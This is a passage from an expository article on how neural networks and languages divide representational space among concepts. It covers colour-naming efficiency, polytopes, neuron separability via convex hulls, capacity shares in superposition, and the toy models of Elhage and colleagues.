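How much of this budget a language uses depends on how sharp the borders between its words are, as well as how many words it has. Six equally common words with sharp borders would have a complexity of about 2.6 bits, while six with blurred borders would need fewer bits. Agarabi and Dyimini, two languages in the survey, both have six major colour categories. Dyimini has the higher complexity because its category for blue is well established, while speakers of Agarabi agree less about blue.

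Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the languages came close to the theoretical limit, with an average β of about 1.03. To test whether any reasonable naming system would do as well, they made 39 altered versions of each language by shifting all its categories around the colour circle. 93% of the real languages achieved a better trade-off than all of their altered versions, and the rest did better than most of theirs.

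In this model, the borders of one category cannot be calculated separately from those of the others. Each word has a score for a given colour, based on how common the word is and how well it fits. In an optimal language, the chance that a speaker uses the word is its score divided by the sum of all the words' scores. A classifier makes the same kind of comparison. Small increases in β change the whole solution, and at certain values a new category appears, as happens with green and blue. Near these values, the model predicts that people will name some colours inconsistently, and the survey shows this in several languages.

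The match is imperfect because the model predicts that yellow emerges first, ahead of black, white and red, but the simplest languages in the survey have no dominant word for yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be reasonably efficient without being optimal. The model also assumes that speakers of every language need to mention a given colour with the same frequency, and the researchers estimated those frequencies from the naming data. They tested the model on languages left out of that estimate, which reduces the risk of circularity.

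The optimal solutions are computed from scratch at each value of β, whereas a real language starts from the words it already has. According to *Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023), the existing vocabulary biases which efficient system a language reaches when it goes from n colour terms to n + 1. Vocabularies that grow this way reach fewer of the possible efficient systems than vocabularies of the same size built from nothing. Real languages seem to fall between fixed prototypes and complete rearrangement. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* (2021) reports that colour naming in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, changed over four decades but stayed close to the limit.

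### Neural networks that invent colour words

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had pairs of neural networks invent colour words. The speaker network received one of the 330 chips and sent a single word. The listener network received that word and two chips, and had to pick the one the speaker had received. The speaker had 1,024 words available, enough to name every chip separately. The only training signal was whether the listener chose correctly.

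The networks nevertheless developed simple systems, with complexities between 0.84 and 2.8 bits. Seven equally common words with sharp borders would need 2.8 bits. All the systems lay near the theoretical limit, and the regions for different words tended to be convex, as in human languages. More precise systems would have won more games. When Chaabouni and colleagues divided the colours with a standard clustering method instead, the resulting systems scored perfectly but needed 3.1 to 5.4 bits. The best networks used 2.2 to 2.7 bits and were right 95% to 99% of the time.

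The limit came mainly from having to send one distinct word at a time. When training let the speaker send blends of words, complexity rose, and the most blended messages were also inefficient. When words had to be distinct, speakers with more neurons developed less complex systems. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that a more capable speaker can find a code that sends fewer bits and still works reasonably well. A larger speaker can therefore divide the space more coarsely, because the message was the scarce resource here.

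Efficiency only partly determines how the space is divided. The shape of a concept's region can also depend on how the system was learned, as well as on the budget and the other concepts. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) found that networks reached efficient, human-like systems when they both communicated and passed their language on to new learners. Communication alone produced this result less clearly.

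*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models that process both images and text converge on 21 common colour terms, rather than the 11 basic categories of human studies. Some models use only core terms, while others add words for light and dark. The choice of language model affected the names independently of how the system processed the image, so the same visual information can support different divisions. The same colour could also get different names on different objects, which a fixed partition of colour space could not produce alone. These results do not show whether the models' colour names are efficient, because the number of terms does not measure complexity in bits.

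These colour-naming results concern the words that people and networks produce. A network could divide colours into seven words at its output and still represent hundreds of shades in its hidden layers. The results are good evidence that a shared budget can shape a whole set of categories at once, but they don't measure how concepts share a network's hidden layers.

### The polytope view

Hidden layers also divide space into regions, even when the regions have no labels. A neuron that turns negative sums into zero is on where its weighted sum is positive and off elsewhere. The border between these two regions is a flat surface called a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a straight line. The borders of a layer's neurons cut the space of its inputs into flat-sided convex regions called polytopes. Within each polytope the same neurons are on, so the layer applies a single linear formula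 plus constants. Later layers cut the space further, and their borders bend where they cross earlier ones.

Ten neurons can cut a plane into at most 56 polytopes. An eleventh adds up to 11 more, because its border can pass through up to 11 existing polytopes, splitting each in two. The old borders stay where they are, as fixed prototypes do. But the border of a neuron in the first layer runs across the entire space, whereas a Voronoi boundary ends where a third region begins. Shifting that border during training to classify one concept better therefore also changes polytopes that contain data for unrelated concepts.

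The polytope view also suggests that a direction can have more than one meaning. If an activation pattern doubles in strength without changing direction, it may cross a border and switch on other neurons in later layers. Its effect then more than doubles or becomes a different effect. When every border passes through the point where all activations are zero, doubling never crosses one, and directions describe the network as well as polytopes do.

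Polytopes are different from concepts, since a concept such as "dog" would normally cover a great many of them, and even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, has polytopes. The partition shows which inputs get the same formula, but researchers still have to find out which polytopes belong together and why. This is hard because the number of polytopes can grow very quickly with the number of neurons.

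### When can neurons separate a concept?

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines precisely when these on-off neurons in a sparse autoencoder separate a concept. The paper treats a concept as the set of its instances, each a point in the space. One neuron separates a concept if it is on for every instance and off for every other data point. A group of neurons does so if all of them are on for every instance and, for every other data point, at least one is off.

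The conditions rely on the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex region that contains them. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If C is the set of instances and D is the set of all other data points, the conditions are:

- One neuron can separate C exactly when Conv(C) and Conv(D) have no point in common.
- A finite group of neurons can separate C exactly when Conv(C) and D have no point in common.

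Here Conv means the convex hull, and D and Conv(D) include their boundaries. The first condition is stricter because the hull of the other data may contain a lot of empty space between them.

If the two hulls do not meet, a neuron can separate them with its border halfway between their closest points. If the hulls do meet, no single neuron can work. A neuron that is on for all the instances is on throughout their hull, and a neuron that is off for all the other points is off throughout theirs, so it would have to be both on and off where the hulls meet. For a group, one can choose a neuron to exclude each unwanted point outside Conv(C), and a finite number of these neurons is enough. But no group can exclude an unwanted point inside Conv(C), because the region where all its neurons are on is convex and contains every instance, so it contains all of Conv(C).

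Suppose concept A occupies the part of a line from 0 to 1, B the part from 2 to 3, and C the part from 4 to 5. The hull of A and C together runs from 0 to 5 and includes all of B, so no single neuron can separate B from the other two. Two neurons can do it together if one is on above 1.5 and the other is on below 3.5. The first is on for B and C, and the second is on for A and B, so both are on only for B.

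If C is absent, the neuron that is on above 1.5 separates B by itself, even though B has not changed. A researcher who studied this neuron using data from only A and B would conclude that it detects B, but this would no longer hold once the data included C. Separation depends only on the data present, so a neuron's region can include empty space that another concept may later occupy.

The result also depends on the number of dimensions. B depended on C because both were on one line with A. If the three concepts are at the corners of a triangle, at (0, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 0), a neuron that is on when the second coordinate is above 0.5 separates B from both A and C. In a space with many more dimensions than concepts, most concepts could have their own neuron if their instances formed tight clusters.

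Under these definitions, adding a concept never makes the old ones easier to separate, because it can only add points to D. If telling one concept from another never takes more than one neuron, k concepts need at most k(k − 1) neurons, so ten concepts need at most 90 and eleven need at most 110. Of the 20 extra neurons, ten go to the new concept and one goes to each of the ten old concepts. Sharing neurons between groups can reduce the total.

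Some concepts don't correspond to any group of neurons that are all on together. Suppose "extreme temperature" covers very cold and very hot, with "mild" in between. The hull of the extreme temperatures includes the mild ones, so any group of neurons that is on for all the extremes is also on for mild weather. This problem would disappear if the data contained no mild temperatures. A later layer could also distinguish the extremes by responding when either a "cold" neuron or a "hot" neuron is on.

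It is even harder for neurons to trace a concept's whole outline, including its borders with empty space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a group of neurons can do this to any accuracy only if the concept is convex, apart from differences too small to affect the measured error. For a smooth, rounded concept in r dimensions, m neurons can reduce the error to at most a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). Doubling the number of neurons lowers this bound by 75% in two dimensions, 50% in three, and only about 13% in eleven.

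These theorems show what a network could achieve with suitable weights, but they don't show that training finds those weights. In an experiment with a trained autoencoder, seven neurons together identified a cluster surrounded by other clusters far better than one neuron did, though still imperfectly.

### Concepts that overlap or nest

A partition assigns each point to only one concept, but the concepts people use often overlap. A photograph can show a dog, a beach and a sunset at once. Concepts also nest, since every dog is an animal. A partition can include "dog" and "other animal", but then "animal" has no region of its own and is a combination of those two.

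The separation theorems allow concepts to overlap or nest, but separation can fail at a concept's edges. If a child concept runs from 2 to 3 and its parent from 0 to 5, the rest of the parent's data extend right up to 2 and 3. A neuron's on-region never includes its own border, so no finite group of neurons can include the points at 2 and 3 while excluding everything just beyond them. This failure affects only those edges, and it disappears if the data have a gap there or if small errors are acceptable. The failure is more serious when the rest of the parent's data lie inside the child's convex hull.

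A partition needs a separate region for every combination of overlapping concepts. Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations, and ten give 1,024. If each property has its own neuron with its own threshold, adding an eleventh property takes only one new neuron, and the old ones can stay unchanged. In the partition, however, the new property splits every region in two if it can occur with every combination, which looks like a change to everything the network represents. The concepts in the same network therefore seem more dependent on each other when it is described by its regions than by its neurons.

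Separate thresholds remove the competition for territory only if the network does not compare the neurons afterwards. Some sparse autoencoders keep only the k neurons with the highest scores and set the others to zero. Several concepts can then be active at once, but a concept is dropped if k others score higher. Even when each neuron has its own threshold, the concepts have to fit into the same number of dimensions. If they are in superposition, a threshold that removes interference from other concepts may also remove weak instances of the neuron's own concept.

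## How is a fixed number of dimensions divided among concepts?

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues define how much of a dimension each concept uses, then calculate how to divide a layer's fixed number of dimensions among concepts to minimize error. In the model they solve exactly, important concepts each get their own dimension, minor ones get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. The other concepts affect each concept's share only through a single number.

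### A concept's share of a dimension

Suppose concept i has the direction w_i, with one coordinate for each neuron. The overlap of two directions, w_i · w_j, is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The concept's capacity share is

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum runs over all the concepts, including i itself. The share is 1 if w_i is at right angles to every other direction, and it falls as the overlaps grow. If the layer doesn't represent a concept at all, its coordinates are all zero and its share counts as 0.

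If the concepts' strengths are uncorrelated and have equal variance, C_i is also the fraction of the variance in a reading along w_i that comes from concept i, and the rest is interference from the other concepts.

In the earlier example, a layer of two neurons carries three concepts along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third direction's overlaps are 1 with itself, 0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second, so its share is 1/(1 + 0.36 + 0.64) = 0.5. The other two shares are about 0.74 and 0.61. All three add up to about 1.85, so this arrangement wastes some of the two available dimensions. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart instead, each overlap between two of them is −0.5, each share is 2/3, and the total is exactly 2.

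The shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, D, so no arrangement in two dimensions can exceed 2. To prove this, we list each concept's overlaps with all N concepts and treat each list as a point in a space with one axis per concept. We then scale every list to length 1. The i-th entry of list i is how far the list extends along its own axis, and C_i is the square of that entry. Because the layer has only D dimensions, all the lists lie in a flat D-dimensional part of the larger space. A unit step along an axis casts a shadow on this flat part, and no list of length 1 in the flat part can extend further along that axis than the shadow's length. Each C_i is therefore at most the squared length of the shadow for its axis, and these squared lengths add up to D.

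With three concepts and two dimensions, the subspace is a plane in three-dimensional space. If the plane contains two of the axes, the unit vectors along the three axes have projections onto it with squared lengths 1, 1 and 0, so two concepts get a dimension each and the third gets none. If the plane is tilted equally towards all three axes, each concept gets 2/3 of a dimension.

### The threshold rule

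A network with limited capacity has to divide it among concepts so that its error is as small as possible. The marginal value of capacity for a concept is how much the error would fall, per unit of capacity, if the concept's share grew slightly. Suppose two concepts each have part of a dimension, and the marginal value is higher for the first. Moving a little capacity from the second to the first would then reduce the error, so the original division was not the best. In the best division, all concepts with partial shares therefore have the same marginal value, which serves as a threshold.

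A concept with a full dimension can have a marginal value above the threshold, because its share cannot exceed 1. A concept with no capacity has a marginal value below the threshold even for the first small amount.

Scherlis and colleagues need only two conditions for this rule. Extra capacity must never increase the error, and each possible division of capacity within the limits must be achievable by some arrangement of directions. They prove that the second condition holds for their definition of capacity, but the rule would also apply to any other definition that meets both.

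Whether concepts share a dimension depends on whether each addition of capacity to a concept helps less or more than the one before. If it helps less (diminishing returns), two equally important concepts with half a dimension each will keep sharing, because moving capacity between them would hurt one more than it helped the other. If it helps more (increasing returns), moving capacity to one concept raises the total benefit, and continues to do so until that concept has a full dimension and the other has none.

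### Why rare concepts share

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solved a small model exactly. The network has to output

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …

where x_i is the strength of concept i on the current input and v_i is its importance. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the strengths and squares it, and the network adds up the results and a constant. With one neuron per concept, it could do this perfectly. With fewer neurons, some of them have to square sums of several strengths, and (x₁ + x₂)² contains the product 2x₁x₂, which has no place in the correct answer.

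The strengths are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected squared error is then

(k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

Here n_i is the squared length of w_i, which is also the importance the network in effect gives concept i. The first sum penalizes errors in these importances, and the second penalizes interference. k is the average of x⁴, which is the kurtosis when the variance is 1.

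Kurtosis is high when a concept is usually absent but strong when it appears. If a concept is either absent or present at one fixed strength, positive or negative, its kurtosis is 1 divided by its frequency. The kurtosis is therefore 2 for a concept present on half of all inputs and 5 for one present on a fifth, whose strength has to be about 2.24 to keep the variance at 1. A bell-shaped distribution of strengths has a kurtosis of 3.

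Only the first part of the error depends on k. Leaving out a concept of importance 1 costs k − 1, because the network misses effects that are rare but large. Interference costs the same at any kurtosis, since the average of x_i²x_j² is 1 for any two independent concepts. This is how the costs compare for three concepts of importance 1 in two dimensions:

| Kurtosis | Present on | Error if all three share equally | Error if one is left out |
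|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 of inputs | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 of inputs | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/5 of inputs | 2.4 | 4 |

Below a kurtosis of 3, returns increase, and the best network leaves one concept out. The formula doesn't determine which of three equal concepts is left out, so in practice it would depend on chance. Above 3, returns diminish and sharing is best. At exactly 3, the two dimensions can be divided among the three equal concepts in any way without changing the error.

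The network that Elhage and colleagues trained on five frequently active features fits this pattern.

### Working out the shares

The formula for capacity makes it possible to replace the overlaps in the error. The squared overlaps of concept i with all the others add up to n_i²/C_i − n_i². After this substitution, the error is a sum of separate terms, one for each concept, and each term contains only that concept's importance, squared length and share. For a given share, the best squared length is

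n_i = (k − 1)v_i / (k − 3 + 2/C_i)

and the marginal value of capacity is 2(n_i/C_i)². With a kurtosis of 5, this equals 8v²/(1 + C)². It falls from 8v² for the first small amount to 2v² for the last, so returns diminish.

According to the threshold rule, n_i/C_i must be the same number, λ, for all concepts with partial shares. Solving for the share at a kurtosis of 5 gives

C = 2v/λ − 1

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. A concept therefore gets nothing if its importance is at most λ/2, and a full dimension if its importance is at least λ. λ takes the value that makes the shares add up to D. For three concepts of importance 1 in two dimensions, 3(2/λ − 1) = 2, so λ is 1.2 and each share is 2/3.

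| Importances of the concepts | λ | Shares of two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1, 1, 0.4 | 0.8 to 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.53 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

In the last two rows, a concept of importance 0.4 gets no dimensions when the others have importances of 1 and 1, but half a dimension when they have importances of 1 and 0.4. Its share changes although the concept itself does not, so its representation is holistic by the earlier definition.

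The dependence is limited, however, because the other concepts affect a concept's share only through λ, and many changes to them leave λ the same. For example, a concept of importance 1 gets half a dimension whether the others are two concepts of importances 1 and 2 or three concepts of importance 1, because λ is the same in both cases. In the second row, raising the importance of the third concept from 2 to 200 has no effect on the others, since it already has a full dimension. In the fourth row, adding a thousand more concepts of importance 0.4 would still leave the two important ones with a dimension each.

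Adding a concept can raise λ or leave it unchanged, so it can reduce the other concepts' shares but never increase them. In the linear network with one hidden unit, by contrast, adding item c caused the network to learn b, because the two items had a property in common. The concepts in this model are independent, so learning one cannot help the network learn another.

A single concept can also have very little effect on the others, even though each concept's share of the dimensions depends on all the others together. If 100 equally important concepts share 50 dimensions, each gets 0.5 of a dimension. Removing one concept raises each remaining share to about 0.505.

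The division depends on how often concepts occur as well as on their importance. With importances of 1, 1 and 0.4, the least important concept gets no share of the dimensions at a kurtosis of 5. At a kurtosis of 11, which corresponds to each concept being present in one input in eleven, it gets 0.21 of a dimension and the other two drop to 0.90 each.

### Blocks

Scherlis and colleagues call an arrangement efficient if its shares add up to exactly D. They prove that the concepts in every efficient arrangement fall into blocks. Directions in different blocks are at right angles, so a concept interferes only with others in its own block. Each block has a whole number of dimensions, and the shares of its concepts add up to that number. Within a block, the squared length of a direction is proportional to the concept's share, and the directions are balanced so that they use all the block's dimensions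 equally.

With importances of 1, 1 and 2, the most important concept forms a block of its own, and the other two share a one-dimensional block. These two interfere with each other but never with the most important concept. But if that concept were absent, each of them would have a full dimension. Concepts can therefore depend on each other without interfering, because they compete for the same dimensions during training. A researcher who searched the trained network for overlapping directions would miss this dependence.

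Block size varies between models. In the quadratic model, all the concepts with partial shares belong to one large block, however many there are. The networks of Elhage and colleagues often form many small blocks, such as two concepts at opposite ends of one line. In a large block, concepts can divide the dimensions in any proportion, but their shares determine the relative lengths of their directions. Small blocks allow more freedom in the lengths, but the shares in each block must add up to a whole number.

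Block size also affects how well people can interpret neurons. If the blocks are small, one can rotate the axes of the layer so that each neuron responds to only a few concepts. In a large block, neurons respond to many concepts no matter how one rotates the axes.

Designers can also build a kind of block into a network by using a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several separate subnetworks and sends each input to only some of them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes small models of this kind, including one with 20 features and three experts of two dimensions each. Dividing the features among the experts limited how far interference spread.

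### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the concepts are independent. The capacity formula counts all overlaps of a given size equally, although an overlap between two concepts that never occur together does no harm. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that such concepts can share a dimension with little interference. Concepts that often occur together may need separate directions, or each may help the network reconstruct the other. The threshold rule can still hold in these cases, but the marginal value of capacity for one concept then depends on which others it occurs with, so a single number can no longer summarize their influence.

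This way of calculating shares also assumes that the concepts are known. In the model, each concept is one of the inputs, but in a large trained network researchers have to find the concepts first, so the shares they calculate depend on which concepts they have found. If three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart and a researcher has found only two of them, each of the two appears to have a share of 0.8 instead of 2/3.

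All concepts in the quadratic model have the same kurtosis, while real concepts range from common to very rare. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which covers features with unequal frequencies, the loss (the error that training reduces) was lower when the frequencies were more unequal, because the representation adapted to them.

Training also has to find the best division. For six concepts in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues varied the importance of one concept and kept the other five at 1. According to the formula, at a kurtosis of 5 the varied concept gets no dimensions below an importance of 0.625 and a full dimension above about 1.43. Their trained networks showed the same overall pattern as their calculations, with the concept's share changing abruptly at low kurtosis and gradually at high kurtosis. The pattern also appeared when the neurons used functions other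 than squaring.

This pattern did not carry over fully to the network of Elhage and colleagues, which has to reconstruct every concept separately rather than output one total. Many concepts in that network kept a share close to half a dimension over a wide range of importances, probably because they formed opposite pairs. With six concepts in three dimensions, a concept could still share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. So a sufficiently important concept does not always get its own dimension.

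The shares in a trained network do not always add up to its number of dimensions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that when a small network had as many dimensions as concepts, each concept got its own dimension at every frequency tested. When the network had 160 rare concepts and 20 dimensions, each concept's share was about 0.08, which adds up to only about 13. The lengths of the concepts' directions showed that the network still represented all 160, so a rule that treated shares below 0.1 as a sign of absence would have wrongly classed every one as missing. The total probably falls short because the formula lowers a concept's share for every overlap, even though neurons that turn negative sums into zero remove some of the interference.

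Scherlis and colleagues propose an alternative definition that leaves no capacity unused. It stretches the space until the directions are balanced, then takes the squared length of each direction as its share. For the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), it gives 0.82, 0.68 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The two definitions agree for efficient arrangements, but for others a concept's share depends partly on which definition a researcher uses. Shi and colleagues also stress that a capacity share describes only the geometry of the directions, not how accurately a later layer can recover a concept or whether the network uses it.

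### The cost of computing

A layer usually has to combine concepts as well as store them. For example, a network that represents "dog" and "beach" might compute "dog on a beach", which is active only when both are. Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing new concepts takes far more dimensions than storing them.

Their argument is based on counting the tasks that one network design must be able to perform. Suppose the network can compute any list of m new concepts, each combining two old ones, if only its weights are changed. The same m concepts can appear in m! different orders, and each order requires different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights. At 8 bits each, they hold 8 million bits, enough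 for at most about 460,000 new concepts. Doubling the number of neurons quadruples the number of weights and raises the limit to about 1.7 million.

In general, n neurons can compute at most n²/log n new concepts, up to a constant factor. But if only a few concepts are active at a time, the number that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit prove that a similar limit on computation holds even if the network may make some errors, and construct a network that comes close to it. The number of parameters is therefore a better measure of a network's capacity to compute concepts than the number of dimensions.

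The limit applies to designs that must be able to perform any task of this kind, and a single fixed task can need less. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes all pairwise combinations of m concepts at once. Each neuron takes input from a random selection of the concepts and turns on when at least two of them are active. To check whether "dog" and "beach" are both active, you average all the neurons that take input from both. Some of these neurons also turn on for other pairs, such as "dog" and "sunset", but if few concepts are active at a time, the average is nearly right.

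If the m original concepts are in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the square root of m, although the number of pairs grows as m². The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, m^(2/3). If each original concept has its own input, the number of neurons grows even more slowly, as a power of log m. These growth rates apply as m becomes very large and are a poor guide to practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that with separate inputs and a million concepts, (log₂ m)⁸ is already about 25 billion.

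A combination can also be readable even if the network never uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide layers with random weights make all pairwise combinations readable. Finding "dog on a beach" in a layer's activations therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it or uses it later.

When many layers compute in succession, small errors can build up. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by following each computation with a layer that rounds the stored values back towards 0 or 1. The network then uses some of its resources to protect concepts from interference rather than to represent more of them.

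The dimensions needed for computation and for storage are easier to compare when both use the same random directions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a layer with k active concepts out of m. When m = k⁴ and k is large, the layer needs about 18k ln k dimensions to make each concept readable and about 50k ln k to detect all pairwise combinations. A neuron that reads a single concept has to distinguish the weakest reading of an active concept from the strongest reading of an inactive one. To detect a pair, it has to distinguish the sum of the two weakest active readings from the sum of the strongest active reading and the strongest inactive one. Pairs need more dimensions because more readings can go wrong, so the directions have to overlap less.

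Errors in such a layer also tend to occur together. Every combination that includes "dog" relies on the same reading of "dog", so if interference makes that reading unusually high, many combinations fail at once. These figures apply when the active concepts are chosen at random. If the network must work for every possible set of active concepts, including those whose directions overlap most, the number of dimensions needed for pairs grows with k² instead of k.

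It is less certain that training produces networks that compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over this. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the same simple function, which sets negative values to zero, to 100 concepts. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 concepts perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that the neurons were computing for more than 50 concepts. But Bhagat and colleagues found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) that the network's design had accidentally mixed the concepts together in the task itself, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

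In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network without the mixing. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled only half the concepts. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, all the concepts shared the neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, each concept then used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve concepts. Moving one concept's activation pattern to another concept's neurons changed the output to the second concept in every pair tested, which is good evidence that the network used this code. The network's outputs were somewhat too weak, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. In this experiment, whether the concepts shared neurons depended on how training penalised errors,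 as well as on the number of neurons, the concepts and their frequencies.

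## How do the other concepts set the direction a concept gets?

The same capacity shares can result from different arrangements of directions. Four concepts in two dimensions get half a dimension each whether their directions are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees or at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The capacity formula squares every overlap, so it ignores whether an overlap is positive or negative. The sign matters, however, in a network that turns negative readings into zero. There, an active concept never causes a positive reading for another when the directions are 90 degrees apart, but it causes false readings of 0.71 for its neighbours when the directions are 45 degrees apart.

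### A network that has to reconstruct its input

Elhage and colleagues studied where directions end up by training small networks to squeeze a list of concept strengths, x, into a few dimensions and then reconstruct it. If the columns of W are the concepts' directions, the activations are Wx and the reconstruction is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and b contains one constant for each concept. Each strength is 0 with probability S and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. Training minimises the average of

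L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of concept i. The researchers varied how often concepts were active, how important they were, and whether they tended to occur together.

The output depends on W only through WᵀW, the table of overlaps. Rotating all the directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so the rotated network gives the same output. Training can therefore determine the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, but their orientation in the space depends on the random starting weights.

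Suppose two concepts share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If only the first is active, at strength 0.7, the readings are 0.7 and −0.7. ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, so both outputs are correct. If the second is also active, at strength 0.4, the activation is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.7 and 0.4. An opposite pair therefore fails only when both concepts are active, which seldom happens if they are rare and independent. Shi and colleagues note that as two such concepts become rarer, a reading with ReLU recovers almost all the variation in both, while any linear reading misses at least half of it.

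### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

In the earlier example of five concepts with unequal importance, the network represented only the four most important when each concept was active on 20% of inputs. Their directions formed two opposite pairs at right angles to each other. When each concept was active on 10% of inputs, the network represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. ReLU removes the negative overlaps without weakening correct readings. Removing the positive ones requires a negative constant, which does weaken correct readings, so the directions must be longer to compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a constant of −0.45, a concept at full strength reads as 1 and its neighbours read as 0. But the same concept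 reads as only 0.28 at strength 0.5, and as 0 below strength 0.31. The trained networks used a slightly negative constant and somewhat longer directions.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important, equally frequent concepts and 30 dimensions to see which arrangements form when no concept has an advantage. The concepts formed opposite pairs over a wide range of frequencies. In other cases, their shares clustered around the values for a few regular shapes.

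| Arrangement | Concepts | Dimensions | Share of each concept | Angles between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 180° |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 120° |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | about 109.5° |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 72° and 144° |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | several |

Larger arrangements combined these shapes at right angles. For example, five concepts in three dimensions formed a triangle, in which each concept had a share of 2/3, and an opposite pair, in which each had a share of 1/2. Five equal shares of 3/5 would also have filled the space.

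As long as there were far more concepts than dimensions, their exact number made little difference. Adding a hundred concepts of the same kind would leave the shapes as they were, but it could change which concepts the shapes include, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Which concepts are neighbours is also random. Five equal concepts can go around a pentagon in 12 orders, all with the same error.

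If the hidden layer also has a ReLU, the concepts' directions can no longer be rotated freely, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues gave such a network ten concepts and five neurons. When the concepts were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single concept. When they were active on 4% of inputs or fewer, each concept had its own pair of neurons, out of the ten pairs that five neurons can form. The frequency of the concepts determined the type of code, but for equally important concepts, which pair each one gets would still be due to chance.

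### Sudden changes between arrangements

A small change in one concept can switch the whole arrangement. In the simplest case, a network has one dimension for two concepts. The first has importance 1, the second has importance I, and each is active with probability p. A network that represents only the first concept outputs a constant for the second, and its average loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). A network that represents the two concepts in opposite directions makes errors only when both are active, and its average loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

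If p is 0.3, these losses are 0.0775I and 0.015(1 + I), so the pair has the lower loss once I exceeds 0.24. Once I exceeds about 4.2, representing only the second concept gives the lowest loss. The first concept therefore has a full-length direction when the second's importance is 4.1 and none when it is 4.3, although nothing about the first concept itself has changed. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of importance and frequency and found the same kind of abrupt switch. In the quadratic model of the previous section, by contrast, the shares of rare concepts changed gradually.

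They also changed the frequency of one concept in a pentagon while keeping the other four active on 5% of inputs. The other directions moved away from that concept's direction when it became more frequent and towards it when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon changed into two opposite pairs, and the rare concept lost its direction. This is close to a direct test of holistic representation, since four concepts got new directions only because a fifth had become rarer.

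Near such a switch, training often got stuck in a pentagon when two pairs would have had a lower loss, or the reverse, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the best result. Within a single run, concepts also sometimes jumped from one share to another or swapped places.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was partly specific to their toy model. The regular shapes appeared when all concepts were independent, equally important and equally frequent, which is unlikely in a real network.

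### Concepts that occur together, or never do

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on sets of concepts that were always active together and on sets in which only one concept could be active at a time. With two sets of two concepts in two dimensions, concepts that excluded each other took opposite directions, where they could never interfere. Concepts that always occurred together took directions at right angles, each opposite a concept from the other set. Opposite directions would have been the worst arrangement for them, because they would have cancelled each other every time.

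Three pairs of joint concepts cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. When the concepts were rare, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side, so partners added to each other's readings instead of cancelling them. When the concepts were active more often, partners merged into a single direction that carried their combined strength, and the network could no longer tell them apart. One pair merged when concepts were active on roughly 5% to 15% of inputs, two at 15% to 20%, and all three above about 25%. The three pairs were statistically identical, so chance must have determined which merged first.

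In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten joint concepts, the directions within each set were nearly at right angles to each other, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. A researcher who tested this network only on inputs from one set would find hardly any superposition.

### Word lists from real text

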